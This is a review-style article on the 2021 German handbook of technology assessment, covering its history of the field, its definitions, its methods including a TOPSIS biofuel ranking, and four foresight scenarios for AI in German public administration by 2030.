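# The 2021 German handbook of technology assessment (Handbuch Technikfolgenabschätzung) and its treatment of digitalisation and AI

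## Technology assessment, the handbook and its standing

Technology assessment (TA) is research into the consequences of technology for society, meant to advise policymakers and the public. Typical subjects are the choice between ways of producing fuel, the use of genetic data in medicine, and automated driving. The German word for it is *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, roughly "estimating the consequences of technology". In a review of the book *Technology assessment in practice and theory*, Fisher (2019) described the field as more than 50 years old and long both celebrated and contested, partly because it works so close to policymakers.

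Böschen, Grunwald and colleagues (2021) collected 29 chapters on technology assessment in *Technikfolgenabschätzung: Handbuch für Wissenschaft und Praxis* ("handbook for science and practice"). Nomos in Baden-Baden published the 498-page German volume.

### Why technology assessment arose

The sociologist Alexander Bogner wrote the opening chapter, a history of TA in three periods: politicisation, democratisation and pragmatisation. This outline comes from his section headings in the publisher's contents list for *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, and the editors' introduction has material that fits each period.

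Bogner's heading for the early years is "Against the dogma of the technical *Sachzwang*". A *Sachzwang* is a constraint imposed by the facts of a matter. Applied to technology, it refers to the belief that technical progress determines its own course and a government only has to carry out what engineers find necessary. Anyone who asks about consequences and alternatives is already disputing this belief. If a country could meet its energy needs in several ways, each with its own harms, somebody has to choose between them, and in a democracy that choice is political.

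The editors trace the demand for TA partly to growing scepticism about technologies already in use, mainly nuclear power and fossil fuels. This scepticism began in politically active circles and later spread much more widely. The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the problem of storing radioactive waste safely for millennia, showed how far unintended consequences can reach in space and time. Parliaments also needed expertise to decide on such matters. Böschen and colleagues count the strengthening of parliamentary democracy among the important motives for founding TA institutions, and treat public reasoning with the help of TA as the opposite of technocracy, or rule by experts.

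Bogner titles the second period, the 1980s and 1990s, "For a democratisation of science and technology". TA had begun as a matter for experts, but from the 1980s its practitioners also involved citizens and civil society groups, both for their local knowledge and values and because participation can make a decision more legitimate. Almost everyone in the disputes over technology came to call for participation, but for different reasons. Drawing on earlier work by Bogner, the editors point out that civil society groups wanted a say in the decision, while politicians and industry hoped to gain legitimacy and shed some of the responsibility.

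Bogner labels the present period "TA as pragmatic innovation management", though the idea is older. In 1991 Ruud Smits and Jeroen Leyten argued that TA should change from a watchdog that warns of dangers into a tracker dog that looks for opportunities. Industry and some politicians had complained that TA was a home for worriers and would end in "technology arrestment". The editors also mention the opposite complaint, that a TA which mainly looks for opportunities ends up winning public acceptance for whatever industry wants to sell. They don't choose between the two complaints, which seems right, because a TA institute can deserve either one depending on who pays for the project and what the question is.

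The three periods overlap. The tracker dog dates from the middle of the second, and the editors still regard policy advice, the oldest form of TA, as the dominant one.

### Institutions that come and go

Parliamentary technology assessment (TA) is carried out by a body that advises a parliament. The US Congress created the model in 1972 with its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995. Böschen and colleagues list this closure first, followed by those of the Danish Board of Technology in 2012 and a Flemish institute in 2013. In Germany, the state of Baden-Württemberg lost its academy for technology assessment in 2002. The European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, which had studied the consequences of scientific and technical developments, had to change its purpose a few years before the handbook came out.

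The editors explain this by TA's ties to decisions. A TA body exists to show people in power their alternatives, and sooner or later it shows them one they would rather not discuss. Irritating them puts the body at risk because it depends on them, whereas a chemistry department does not usually depend on the people its findings inconvenience. The editors connect this with another oddity of the field, that most TA research takes place in separate research organisations rather than in universities. They call TA's institutional position both established and precarious.

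Their examples on the other side are two German bodies. ITAS, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, belongs to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, had been advising the federal parliament for about thirty years when the handbook appeared. The editors say both have expanded their activities and reputation. That may well be true, but Armin Grunwald, one of the four editors, runs both, so he is partly describing his own institutions.

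Some of TAB's work is keeping in close contact with members of parliament. It deals with the Bundestag committee for education, research and technology assessment. TAB's *Brief Nr. 51* describes how, in September 2019, the office invited members, parliamentary staff and outside experts to the first "TAB in the foyer" after a committee meeting, with objects to try out by hand. TAB wanted to repeat the event every year, but pandemic rules prevented the second one.

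The handbook's chapter on parliamentary TA, by Walter Peissl and Reinhard Grünwald (not the editor, Grunwald), covers the history of parliamentary TA bodies, their different models and the challenges they face. One figure places them amid the tensions between parliament, science and the public. One table lists the members of EPTA, the European network of these bodies, as of August 2020, and another sorts the institutions by a common set of criteria. Readers can use the tables to look up which parliament has what kind of adviser.

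### The editors and their book

Grunwald is the best known of the four editors. *Handbuch Technikethik*, a related handbook on the ethics of technology (Grunwald and Hillerbrand 2021), lists him as professor of the philosophy of technology at KIT and head of TAB. Stefan Böschen holds the chair of technology and society at RWTH Aachen University, and the university's publication database lists Böschen and colleagues under that chair. Christine Rösch co-wrote two of the handbook's methods chapters, on sustainability assessment and on decisions with several criteria. Bettina-Johanna Krings has written on technology in industrial production. All four signed the introduction and the conclusion.

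Between those two pieces the chapters fall into five parts.

| Part | Chapters | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. TA over time | 5 | Bogner's history, then life sciences, digitalisation, mobility and energy |
| 2. Institutional settings | 5 | Parliaments, the public, ministries and agencies, companies, science |
| 3. Theoretical perspectives | 6 | Kinds of knowledge, values, democracy, action shared between people and machines |
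| 4. Analysis and evaluation | 7 | Systems analysis, sustainability, foresight, participation, real-world laboratories |
| 5. Future TA | 6 | Human rights, post-growth economics, science communication, global TA |

The book comes closest to particular technologies in the four fields of part 1. Regine Kollek's chapter on the life sciences has sections on engineering genes, plants and humans, and its topics include biobanks, embryo selection and the protection of genetic data. Jan-Felix Schrape wrote the chapter on digitalisation. Silke Zimmer-Merkle, Torsten Fleischer and Jens Schippl follow mobility from the first years of transport advice through telematics to automated driving. They also use myCopter, a project on small personal aircraft, to show how TA that starts from a social problem can meet TA that starts from a new device. Bert Droste-Franke's chapter on energy goes through four stages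 and, for each, sets developments in society beside researchers' findings and advice.

The editors open their introduction with Montaigne's preface to the *Essais*, in which he promises the reader an honest account without embellishment. They then say that their own book is not a handbook in the classical sense, which they take to be a store of a discipline's settled knowledge. TA is not a discipline of that kind, because it takes its questions from problems in society and borrows its methods from economics, sociology or environmental science as each problem requires. The editors therefore want to give guidance on producing TA knowledge, and not simply collect it.

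The Handbuch Technikfolgenabschätzung is meant to do three things. It should help the field reassure itself about its identity by reflecting on its experience and results. It should serve as a compass, with rules of thumb for studying innovations and their consequences and for fitting the resulting knowledge to its context. And it should show the directions in which technology assessment is already starting to develop.

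The introduction explains fairly clearly why a field of this age still needs the first task. Think tanks and other advisers now also offer to reflect on the consequences of technology. Faced with disputes over whose knowledge should count, many TA researchers have fallen back on organising the process, bringing the parties together and running citizens' meetings. The editors concede that this raises the question of what TA researchers are experts in. Much of the handbook tries to answer that question, so an outsider who only wants to look up the likely effects of some technology will find it roundabout, though the subject index and a separate index of institutions, methods and persons help. The German National Library aptly catalogues *Technikfolgenabschätzung* as an *Aufsatzsammlung*, a collection of essays.

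### Is it the reference work of the NTA?

The handbook does not appear to be an official reference work of the Netzwerk Technikfolgenabschätzung (NTA), the network of people and institutions doing TA in the German-speaking countries. Its title page lists four editors and a publisher, but not the network. Böschen and colleagues describe the book as the result of a discussion among many members of the "TA community", who took part as authors and editors, but that community is not the same as a network with a membership list. The editors thank the authors, and they mention the NTA only to illustrate that new institutions have taken up TA and joined the network.

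Nomos publishes some books that openly state a tie to the NTA. *Gesellschaftliche Transformationen* (2021), for example, grew out of the network's eighth conference and begins with a section on it. The handbook has no such label, but this is only weak evidence against a formal tie, since many of the same people may have been involved in both books. The evidence supports calling it a handbook by members of the German-speaking TA community, but a claim that the NTA formally commissioned or endorsed it would need separate evidence.

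The book's reception is harder to establish. ITAS's *New handbook on technology assessment* (2021) announced it in June 2021 as a "comprehensive account" of the field by leading researchers, but this praise should count for little because the book is by the institute's own director. That December, Georg Kamp's three-page review, *Update und Kompendium* (2021), appeared in *TATuP*, a TA journal that publishes in German and English. The title means "update and compendium", so Kamp evidently thought the book both brought the field up to date and gathered it together. The idea of a compendium is closer to a classical handbook than the editors' own description is. The review is free to read, and the social science repository SSOAR also has a copy.

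*TATuP* is close to the editors, however. Its editorial office appears to be at ITAS, judging by the byline of TATuP's *TA-Fokus* (2020), and the issue with Kamp's review, TATuP's *Designing, shaping and experiencing AI systems* (2021), has a regular section of news from the NTA. A review there shows that the field noticed its own handbook, as one would expect, but it doesn't show how often lecturers assign the book or how much later research relies on it. Reviews in more distant journals would be better evidence, but they are hard to find.

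Such a book certainly has a place in teaching. Alfons Bora, a sociologist at Bielefeld University, wrote in 2013 that TA was widely represented in university courses. But Grunwald has written a strong competitor to the handbook for that purpose.

### Grunwald's textbook and the English handbook

Grunwald published the first German-language introduction to TA about twenty years before its third edition came out in 2022. According to ITAS's *New textbook on technology assessment* (2022), the book is meant for students and people changing careers. In 283 pages, Grunwald, its only author, covers TA's history, practice and theory, and the expectations people have of it, with examples from research projects. The third edition adds material on the pandemic, the crisis of many democracies and how to handle visionary claims about future technology. A fourth edition, *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Grunwald,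 2025), followed in May 2025, again updated throughout. The e-book costs €26.90, while most of the handbook's chapters are behind the publisher's paywall.

The textbook is the obvious place for a newcomer to start. It has one voice and one line of argument, and Grunwald has revised it twice since the handbook appeared, while Nomos still lists the handbook in its first edition. The handbook's strength is that specialists wrote it. A reader who already knows what TA is and has to run a participation exercise, or compare several fuels on cost and sustainability, gets a whole chapter by people who have done it. But digital technology changes within months, so a handbook that went to press in early 2021 goes out of date faster than a textbook with a new edition every three years.

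In November 2024, ITAS's *New TA handbook out now* (2024) announced the *Handbook of Technology Assessment*, a 494-page English volume from the British publisher Edward Elgar, with Grunwald as sole editor. Grunwald is reported as saying that the time was ripe for a handbook dedicated to the field, although the German one had appeared three years earlier. The reason given is the worldwide spread of TA, and the new book does have a wider reach. Contributors from Europe and beyond cover TA in different states and regions as well as single technologies, and the intended readers include scholars, practitioners and students.

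Some people worked on both books. Böschen and Krings also wrote for the English volume, and Fleischer and Schippl wrote there about autonomous vehicles, a subject close to theirs in the German one. The *Handbook of technology assessment* also lists case studies with no counterpart among the German chapters, such as one on climate engineering and one on chatbots by Rinie van Est, Linda Kool and Lambèr Royakkers. Reception of the English volume already extends beyond its authors' institutes, as the journal *Science, Technology and Society* put a three-page *Book review* (2026) online in March 2026.

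## How the handbook defines technology assessment

The handbook's editors needed a definition of technology assessment (TA) that included all of a very mixed field but still identified its work as science. Böschen and colleagues define TA as a research practice. Its motive is to gain reflexive knowledge, its object is dynamic and complex socio-technical constellations, and its purpose is to advise policymakers.

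In the handbook, reflexivity is the capacity of those who shape technology to examine its consequences and their own assumptions. For example, a transport ministry planning roads for automated cars would become more reflexive if its staff noticed they had assumed that everyone would keep owning a car. The editors follow Grunwald in holding that all technology assessment shares an interest in reflexivity, and they think this interest covers older aims such as early warning, spotting opportunities and supporting democratic debate. A socio-technical constellation is a technology together with the social arrangements that shape it and are shaped by it. For the car, these would include fuel stations, traffic law and commuting habits. The editors also understand policy advice broadly, so that it includes public debate and the design of technology as well as the decisions of parliaments and ministries.

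This definition would cover nearly anyone who thinks about technology, so the editors narrow it. They exclude everyday assessments of technology, such as comparing two phones on price and performance, and a firm's internal questions, such as how to make its workflow more efficient. TA deals with aspects of technology that matter collectively and need political handling, such as safety standards, data protection or the priorities of research funding. TA researchers may work on a product, but unlike market researchers, they then have to bring in criteria that matter to society. The editors also distinguish advising from deciding, saying that TA researchers contribute to solving a problem but have neither the ability nor the legitimacy to solve it themselves.

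Within these limits, TA has three defining features. First, it studies consequences, by which the editors mean the effects of how, where and for what people use a technology more than the effects of the device itself. Research into how a technology came about mainly serves to avoid unwanted consequences, so a pure history of the diesel engine would not be TA. Second, TA is scientific. Its researchers are judged by the usual academic standards of refereed papers, outside funding and the training of young researchers, which rules out campaigning and an experienced engineer's hunches, even good ones. Third, TA is meant to advise. Its researchers produce results for people outside science, so a sociologist who studies data centres out of curiosity is doing science but not TA.

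Members of the field had already questioned whether these features are enough. Torgersen (2018), in *Die verborgene vierte Dimension* ("the hidden fourth dimension"), proposed adding normative reflection, which means thinking openly about the values in an assessment. Böschen and Dewald (2018), one of whom was an editor of the handbook, wanted to re-examine all three features in *TA as expertise for contextualization* because of changes in innovation and public disputes over expertise. The handbook keeps the three features and deals with values separately. The discussion continued after it was published. Nentwich (2023), in *Wissenschaftliche Technikfolgenabschätzung*, describes a field that ranges from organising expert hearings in parliaments to basic research, and tries again to define and classify the scientific part of it.

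### Optimising a technology or looking for alternatives

The editors quote two older definitions of technology assessment. One comes from a 2000 version of guideline 3780 of the Association of German Engineers (VDI). Under the guideline, assessors work in a planned and organised way. They analyse the state of a technology and how it could develop, estimate the direct and indirect consequences of the technology and of possible alternatives, judge these consequences by defined goals and values, and work out options for action. The consequences include technical, economic, ecological, social and health effects. The other definition, by Büetschi and colleagues (2004), describes technology assessment as a scientific, interactive and communicative process that helps the public and politicians form opinions on the social aspects of science and technology.

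Böschen and colleagues classify the VDI's definition as "technical optimisation" and the later one, by Büetschi and colleagues, as "thinking in alternatives". This division is a little too neat, since the VDI's definition expressly includes alternatives. The bigger difference seems to be when the values are decided. In the VDI's definition, an expert applies goals that were set before the assessment began, whereas for Büetschi and colleagues, people are still making up their minds during the assessment.

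A researcher who optimises models a bounded system, leaving out most of its surroundings, and works out which option performs best within it. Sand (2021), in the handbook chapter *RRI und Postwachstumsökonomie als Herausforderungen für die Technikfolgenabschätzung*, gives a typical example in which TA researchers model petrol and electric engines as systems, compare them and may recommend switching to the more energy-efficient one. A researcher who thinks in alternatives also considers the surroundings, and might ask whether the city needs so many cars of either kind.

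The editors borrow from Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy, the contrast between opening up a decision and closing it down, and like him they want each stance to challenge the other. Any calculation has to draw a boundary around the system it covers, but where to draw it is a choice. Once a society has built the winning option, it is committed for a long time, so somebody should question the boundary first. The editors say less about how closing down should challenge opening up, but two reasons are easy to supply. A researcher who only opens up options never helps a ministry to choose, and a calculation can show that an attractive alternative doesn't work.

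Krings, another of the editors, had argued for a stronger version with Dobroć and other colleagues in *A program of alternatives* (2018). The paper starts from the industrial sociologist Lothar Hack's observation that industrial societies keep translating social problems into narrow technical ones. It argues that TA researchers should ask how people want to live before turning to technical possibilities. Its example is the FabLab, a workshop where lay people can use 3D printers and laser cutters. The idea came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but in 2010 a community set up the first lab run by its own members, and by 2018 there were more than 1,000 FabLabs, most of them small and community-run. The example is modest, since a FabLab is still built around machines, but it shows people using digital manufacturing outside industry and on different terms.

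### What TA researchers do, and what they know

The handbook divides technology assessment (TA) into three functions: advice, communication and construction. In advice, experts inform a parliament, a ministry or an agency such as Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. Communication covers public dialogue and participation. In construction, TA researchers join the people developing a technology, at a university or in a firm, and bring knowledge of consequences and values into the design while it can still change. Grunwald had earlier sorted TA by audience, into policy advice, public dialogue and TA for companies. The editors prefer to sort by function because researchers often perform several functions at once for the same audience.

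All three forms usually involve some statement about the future. In 1994 the sociologist Johannes Weyer wrote that TA theorists discuss why nobody can anticipate the future, while TA practitioners give their clients reports that anticipate it. The editors quote this criticism and don't really rebut it, conceding that theory often seems far removed from everyday project work.

In *Rationalisierung oder reflexive Verwissenschaftlichung?*, Gloede (1992) had already partly answered Weyer's charge by observing that TA researchers were increasingly comparing policy options, for instance through scenarios, instead of making forecasts. Such a comparison can be useful even if none of the scenarios comes true, and any decision based on it changes the conditions from which the scenarios started. But Gloede admitted that researchers still need well-founded assumptions about cause and effect, so each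 option comes with a conditional prediction. Weyer's charge therefore applies much more strongly to reports that present a single expected future than to those that compare options and state their assumptions.

The editors also ask what TA researchers are experts in. Böschen and Dewald answer that they are experts in contextualisation, which roughly means relating knowledge about a technology to the situation in which people will use it and argue about it. They distinguish a simple from a reflexive mode of contextualisation and want researchers to choose between them case by case. The handbook largely adopts the same answer, since its editors call it a book about the need for contextualising TA and strategies for doing it. This answer is plausible but hard to test. An experiment can show that a toxicologist was wrong, but it is less clear what would show that a researcher had contextualised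 badly, except perhaps that the assessment missed a consequence or an affected group that turned out to matter.

### Near enough to advise, far enough to judge

TA researchers must also continually work out how close TA stands to politics, science, the public and business, which the editors call position work (*Positionsarbeit*). The editors build on Gloede, who argued that TA researchers cannot stay out of the politics of technology, because nobody can fully separate the facts of a problem from the way society perceives it. Politicians and others will use the findings strategically whether or not the researchers want them to. Gloede recommended "relative distance" from politics, the academic disciplines and the public, and some modesty about how far one's results hold.

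Gloede wanted technology assessment (TA) to combine closeness with distance. He thought that an appeal to science does not keep politicians at a distance. Keeping that distance requires enough basic funding, a legal form that protects independence and a supervisory structure that allows for argument, and even these may not be enough. Researchers should stay close to the disciplines, whose scholars check their results, without adopting the disciplines' research programmes. In 1992, TA was too far from the public, who hardly participated. Böschen and colleagues think this distance is now disappearing, and that TA researchers have to find new boundaries if they want to keep their authority as experts.

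The editors treat sustainability as TA's guiding aim and democracy as its political principle. They consider both normative premises settled, so that researchers need not argue for them afresh in every project. They claim a consensus on sustainability at all levels of society, while noting that its ecological side still dominates. They justify democracy by TA's origins in the support of democratic decision-making. But people who agree on sustainability in general may well disagree once they have to weigh cheap clean energy against a protected landscape, so the premises probably save researchers less work than the editors hope.

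Three of the five remaining kinds of position work are institutional, cultural and epistemic. Institutional position work deals with the influence of neighbouring institutions. For example, academic evaluators often give TA researchers no credit for useful advice, and cooperation with business is rare, partly because firms want to keep knowledge private while TA researchers want to work in public. Cultural position work deals with ideas that shape how people think about technology, such as progress, freedom and human autonomy. Epistemic position work deals with the tension between optimising and thinking in alternatives.

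The remaining two kinds, according to the publisher's contents list, are political and temporal position work. The temporal kind presumably includes the question of when to assess a technology. Gloede cites the Collingridge dilemma on this question, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time people know them, the technology is too entrenched to steer.

Relative distance is hardest to keep for an assessment unit inside the organisation that develops the technology. Even in an ordinary joint project, TA researchers may be advising members of their own team. If the assessors and developers also share an employer, the employer understandably wants in-house consulting, which endangers an independent and comprehensive assessment. The assessors look for weak points while the developers hope for success, and the editors consider conflicts of interest almost unavoidable.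 Even assessors who resist the pressure will find it hard to convince outsiders that they did.

Gloede's conditions show how vulnerable such a unit is to pressure from the organisation whose work it judges. It typically has no legal form of its own, and that organisation funds it. Gloede wanted different groups in society to have roughly equal influence on how researchers frame the problem, but here management can frame it alone. He also advised researchers to consider turning down a commission whose terms don't fit the problem, which employees can hardly do. The remaining safeguard is a public procedure, which Gloede thought lets both scientists and citizens check the findings.

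An employer could therefore guarantee the unit a right to publish and a budget fixed for several years. The editors prescribe no such guarantees for this case, but they recommend clearly regulated procedures for dealings with politics, and that idea would apply here too. They should know the problem first-hand, because Grunwald's institute, ITAS, belongs to a technical university that develops new technologies. Being close to the developers also helps assessors hear of a design early enough to change it.

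### Neutral advice and the wish to change society

TA researchers long treated neutrality as a condition of independent advice. Neutrality is harder to maintain if they also help design technologies or run projects meant to make a town more sustainable. The editors ask what entitles TA researchers to intervene with their own agenda. Linda Nierling, Leonhard Hennen and Helge Torgersen wrote the handbook's chapter on normativity. Its section headings go from neutrality to normativity, then to the tension between distance and engagement, and finally to whether normative TA is a "transformative science", meaning research that aims to change society.

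The three authors have also written about the role of values elsewhere. In *Normativität in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, Nierling and Torgersen ask whether researchers should stay impartial or take a position when values conflict. In *Max Weber revisited*, Hennen (2019) returns to the sociologist known for the rule that scientists should not present value judgements as findings. Hennen objects to the common label "value-free" because Weber also held that social science depends on a relation to values. For example, researchers study nuclear waste because people care about the safety of later generations, but they can still report honestly on whether a container leaks.

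Values can also be the object of an assessment. In *Ethische Technikfolgenabschätzung als Kartografie situativer Wertungskonflikte*, Weydner-Volkmann (2019) draws on John Dewey's pragmatism and proposes mapping the conflicts of values in a given situation. The person mapping them needs a good grasp of the norms involved but can leave the choice between them to others. Nierling and Torgersen later included both sides of the dispute in the title of their book, *Die neutrale Normativität der Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("the neutral normativity of technology assessment"). The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *A neutral science despite fake news?* (2020) introduces the book as a study of how TA can stay neutral while strengthening democracy.

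Sand's distinction between degrees of involvement may be the most useful one. Many TA researchers aspire to be honest brokers, who look at a debate impartially, point out neglected alternatives and leave the decision to others. Sand replies that there are no pure observers, since an institute that organises a citizens' meeting is already taking part. Responsibility increases with involvement, so an institute that writes a report for a committee carries less responsibility than one whose staff sit in the design team.

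Responsible research and innovation (RRI), a guiding idea in EU research policy since about 2012, draws TA researchers further into the innovation process. René von Schomberg, who promoted it at the European Commission, wants innovators and other groups in society to share responsibility for the direction of innovation, based on common goals from the EU's treaties. Sand does not see TA and RRI as rivals, since both rely on anticipation and participation. Harro van Lente and colleagues had suggested that RRI could be read as criticising TA for considering only "hard" impacts. Sand counters that early TA publications on nanotechnology already discussed self-determination and distributive justice. He accepts, however, that RRI projects pressure TA institutes to give up their role as observers.

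Post-growth economics is the more radical challenge. Niko Paech, one of its best-known German advocates, argues that innovation cannot free economic growth from ecological damage, because new equipment either turns old equipment into scrap or adds to the total in use. He wants to dismantle industrial supply systems step by step and rely more on repair and subsistence. His view contradicts a core belief of TA, that technologies have both good and bad consequences. Sand defends this belief with examples such as cancer treatment and protection from natural disasters, but he also thinks it quite possible that TA researchers have not questioned growth enough.

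Sand still holds that TA researchers cannot in good conscience recommend reforms that lack broad public support, and when he wrote, no party in the Bundestag questioned growth. This is a good argument against a TA institute campaigning for post-growth, but a much weaker one against an institute assessing it. The editors separate advice from decision, and an option needs a majority only when parliament votes on it, not when researchers describe it. An honest broker should therefore include unpopular options. Sand partly supports such assessment. He wants TA researchers to examine the side effects of dismantling industry as they would those of any technology, and to compare new devices more often with repair and renovation. In the comparison of petrol and electric engines, that would mean adding the option of keeping the cars people already have.

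## The handbook's methods, with scenarios for AI in public administration

Part 4 of the handbook has seven chapters on how TA researchers analyse and judge technologies. Witold-Roger Poganietz and Roh Pin Lee cover systems analysis, in which researchers model a technology together with its surroundings. The captions in the publisher's contents list show that they sort their questions by society, technology, economy, environment and politics. Jürgen Kopfmüller and Rösch write about integrative sustainability assessment, which judges a technology by ecological, economic and social goals together. Multi-criteria analysis is a way to rank options when such goals conflict.

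Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, while vision assessment examines the pictures of the future that people already hold. Antje Grobe's chapter on participation covers ways of involving citizens and includes a diagram of a pyramid of participation. Oliver Parodi and Richard Beecroft write about real-world laboratories (*Reallabore*), where researchers and local people test a change in a real place, such as a city district, and study the results.

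Multi-criteria analysis and foresight are the easiest methods to follow in detail, because the chapters on them take examples from studies that are free to read. The two methods also roughly match the editors' two attitudes, technical optimisation and thinking in alternatives.

### Ranking three kinds of petrol

The chapter on multi-criteria analysis, by Martina Haase and four co-authors, takes its worked example from an earlier paper. *Multi criteria decision analysis for sustainability assessment of 2nd generation biofuels* (Haase, Babenhauserheide and Rösch, 2020) compares three ways of making petrol. Two use bioliq, a process that turns plant matter into gas and then into fuel, with wheat straw as the raw material in one and forest residues in the other. The third is ordinary oil refining.

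The researchers judged each fuel by one criterion for each dimension of sustainability. For ecology, they combined 13 indicators, such as climate change, acidification and human toxicity, into a single figure per litre. For the economy, they used the manufacturing cost, which was 39 cents a litre for refinery petrol, 147 for fuel from straw and 158 for fuel from wood. For society, they counted jobs per million litres, which came to about 2 at the refinery, 11 for straw and 12 for wood.

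Nobody can add cents to jobs, so the next step is to remove the units. Haase and colleagues use a method called TOPSIS, the "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution". They divide each figure by the square root of the sum of the three fuels' squared figures for that criterion, and multiply the result by the criterion's weight. Each fuel then has three numbers, like the coordinates of a point in space. The researchers add two imaginary fuels, one with the best value on every criterion and one with the worst. If S⁺ is a fuel's distance from the best point and S⁻ its distance from the worst, then

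score = S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻)

A fuel that was best on everything would score 1, and one that was worst on everything would score 0.

The weights have to come from somebody's values. Haase and colleagues use three profiles from the cultural theory of risk instead of real stakeholders. The individualist thinks in the short term, accepts only proven effects and puts the economy first. The hierarchist trusts policy to avoid many problems and puts ecology first. The egalitarian thinks in the long term, fears catastrophes and puts social effects first. Each profile gives 56% of the weight to its first priority, 33% to its second and 11% to its third.

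| Profile | Weights: economy / ecology / social | Straw | Wood | Refinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 56 / 33 / 11 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Hierarchist | 33 / 56 / 11 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Egalitarian | 11 / 33 / 56 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

With the individualist's weights, for example, petrol from wood lies about 0.20 from the worst point and 0.30 from the best, so it scores 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The individualist therefore chooses refinery petrol, while the hierarchist and the egalitarian choose wood. But the individualist's choice isn't very firm. The individualist would switch to wood if the economy's weight fell below 45%, if refinery petrol cost more than 70 cents a litre to make, or if petrol from wood cost less than 90 cents.

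The choice of indicators matters about as much as the weights. On the combined ecological figure, straw does no better than oil, although its climate figure is far better, at −358 kg of CO₂ equivalent per tonne of fuel against +799 kg. Both climate figures stop at the factory gate, so they exclude burning the fuel. Haase and colleagues also ran the calculation with only the three indicators that have the most reliable methods: climate change, the ozone layer and fine particles. Straw then overtook refinery petrol for the hierarchist, while wood and refinery petrol both scored 0.50 for the individualist. Stakeholders who argue only about weights could easily miss the choice of indicators because it looks like a technical matter.

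The social criterion is the weakest part. The social issues in the research programme behind the paper were innovation potential, public acceptance and local added value, but the paper counts only jobs. A plant that needs more workers to make the same fuel therefore scores better on this criterion. If one drops jobs and keeps the egalitarian's other two weights in proportion, wood still comes first, but straw falls from second place to last. TOPSIS also lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another, which anyone who treats a climate limit as absolute would reject.

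Haase and colleagues planned to replace the profiles with workshops and interviews. Four of the chapter's five authors later returned to the problem of where weights come from in Wulf, Haase and colleagues (2023), *Weighting factor elicitation for sustainability assessment of energy technologies*. Even perfect weights can only rank the options a study includes. The fuel study included only petrol options, so it could not have recommended a battery car running on wind power. That car came first for both 2020 and 2050 when Haase and co-authors used TOPSIS to compare whole cars.

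### How experts built four futures for 2030

Kerstin Cuhls of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research wrote the foresight chapter, *Methoden der prospektiven Technologiebetrachtung / Technikvorausschau* (2021), which gives two examples. The first, judging by the chapter's captions, is a set of four paths to AI in public administration. The second is BOHEMIA, a European Commission project that used a Delphi survey, in which experts judge statements about the future and can respond to each other's views.

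The AI example comes from *Exekutive KI 2030* (2018), by Opiela, Mohabbat Kar and colleagues, who worked at a centre for public-sector IT funded by the federal interior ministry. Cuhls and a colleague guided the process. The acknowledgements name 17 experts, including sociologists, computer scientists, officials from two interior ministries, a TA researcher from Vienna and employees of T-Systems and a games company. The list includes no trade union or group representing benefit claimants, although the scenarios are largely about caseworkers and claimants.

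The group limited its question to ordinary administrative work, such as that of a citizens' office, and to the year 2030. At a first workshop the experts chose 15 factors and collected three to five assumptions about how each might develop. After revision, 13 factors remained, with two or three assumptions each. For example, the assumptions about who decides were that a human does, that a machine does, or that it depends on the case.

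This still allows more than 470,000 combinations, many of which contradict themselves. For instance, a national AI programme hardly fits a government that is unwilling to invest. The researchers therefore entered the assumptions in a matrix, checked which were compatible, and used software to assemble four consistent paths. At a second workshop, the experts developed and named the paths and discussed why authorities might use almost no AI.

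The scenarios are not forecasts, and Opiela and colleagues write that none will happen exactly as described. Cuhls (2025) explains in *Narrationen in der Szenarien-Arbeit* that each scenario should be internally consistent but may contradict the others, because the future is open and people can shape it. Critics could therefore fairly object that a scenario contradicts itself, or that the whole set misses a development that turned out to matter.

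### The four scenarios and the recommendations

In "The fabulous world of AI", a popular service for finding lost pets sets off widespread enthusiasm for AI. The state invests heavily, requires people and firms to disclose data, and lets data protection lapse. Biased systems cause deaths, which leads to very strict quality controls. By 2030 officials are no longer allowed to decide on public contracts or hiring, because they might favour their friends. The scenario isn't entirely consistent, since only a few staff remain in the story but the workforce is constant in the report's overview table.

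"AI, saviour born of necessity" is set in an economic crisis. Authorities buy systems off the shelf to keep services going with fewer staff. Officials formally make the decisions, but they have so many cases that they usually follow the AI's recommendations without checking them. In an invented diary entry, a caseworker describes the job as taking the blame for the machine. A freelancer with a complicated income keeps getting wrong housing-benefit decisions and can't afford the software assistant that would prepare her data for the authority.

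In one scenario, a national AI push at a time of trade conflict produces "StaaKI", short for *Staats-KI* or "state AI". The state restricts companies' use of data but pools its own data. Processing times fall by 65% on average and most people are pleased, but protesters warn that a later authoritarian government could use the same infrastructure.

In "May contain traces of AI", machine learning has stopped advancing and the public has turned against it. Authorities use it as a special tool in a few areas, under strict rules.

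| Scenario | Who decides | Main suppliers | Who answers for errors | Checks on systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabulous world | AI alone in critical areas | Many competing firms | Largely the manufacturer | Certification and checks in use |
| Saviour | Officials on paper, AI in practice | A few international firms | The official in charge | The manufacturer's own seal |
| StaaKI | Human or machine, by type of case | German developers with state backing | The federal budget | Rules for development and use, no certificate yet |
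| Traces of AI | Officials, after preparatory work by AI | A wide range of firms | The authority using it | Certification for each field of use |

Opiela and colleagues draw their recommendations from all four scenarios. They want authorities to keep checking which tasks suit AI, to start small and expand only what works, and to monitor the effects on society as well as the output. Politicians should settle acceptable error rates openly. With face recognition, for example, somebody has to decide how many innocent people the police may stop to catch one more suspect. The state should build its own expertise and encourage more suppliers. Citizens should be able to refuse AI where possible, without being disadvantaged for it, and officials need legal, organisational and psychological conditions that let them depart from an AI's recommendation. This last proposal is probably the most useful,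 because officials may simply follow the AI even when a rule requires a human decision.

### German administration in 2025 and 2026

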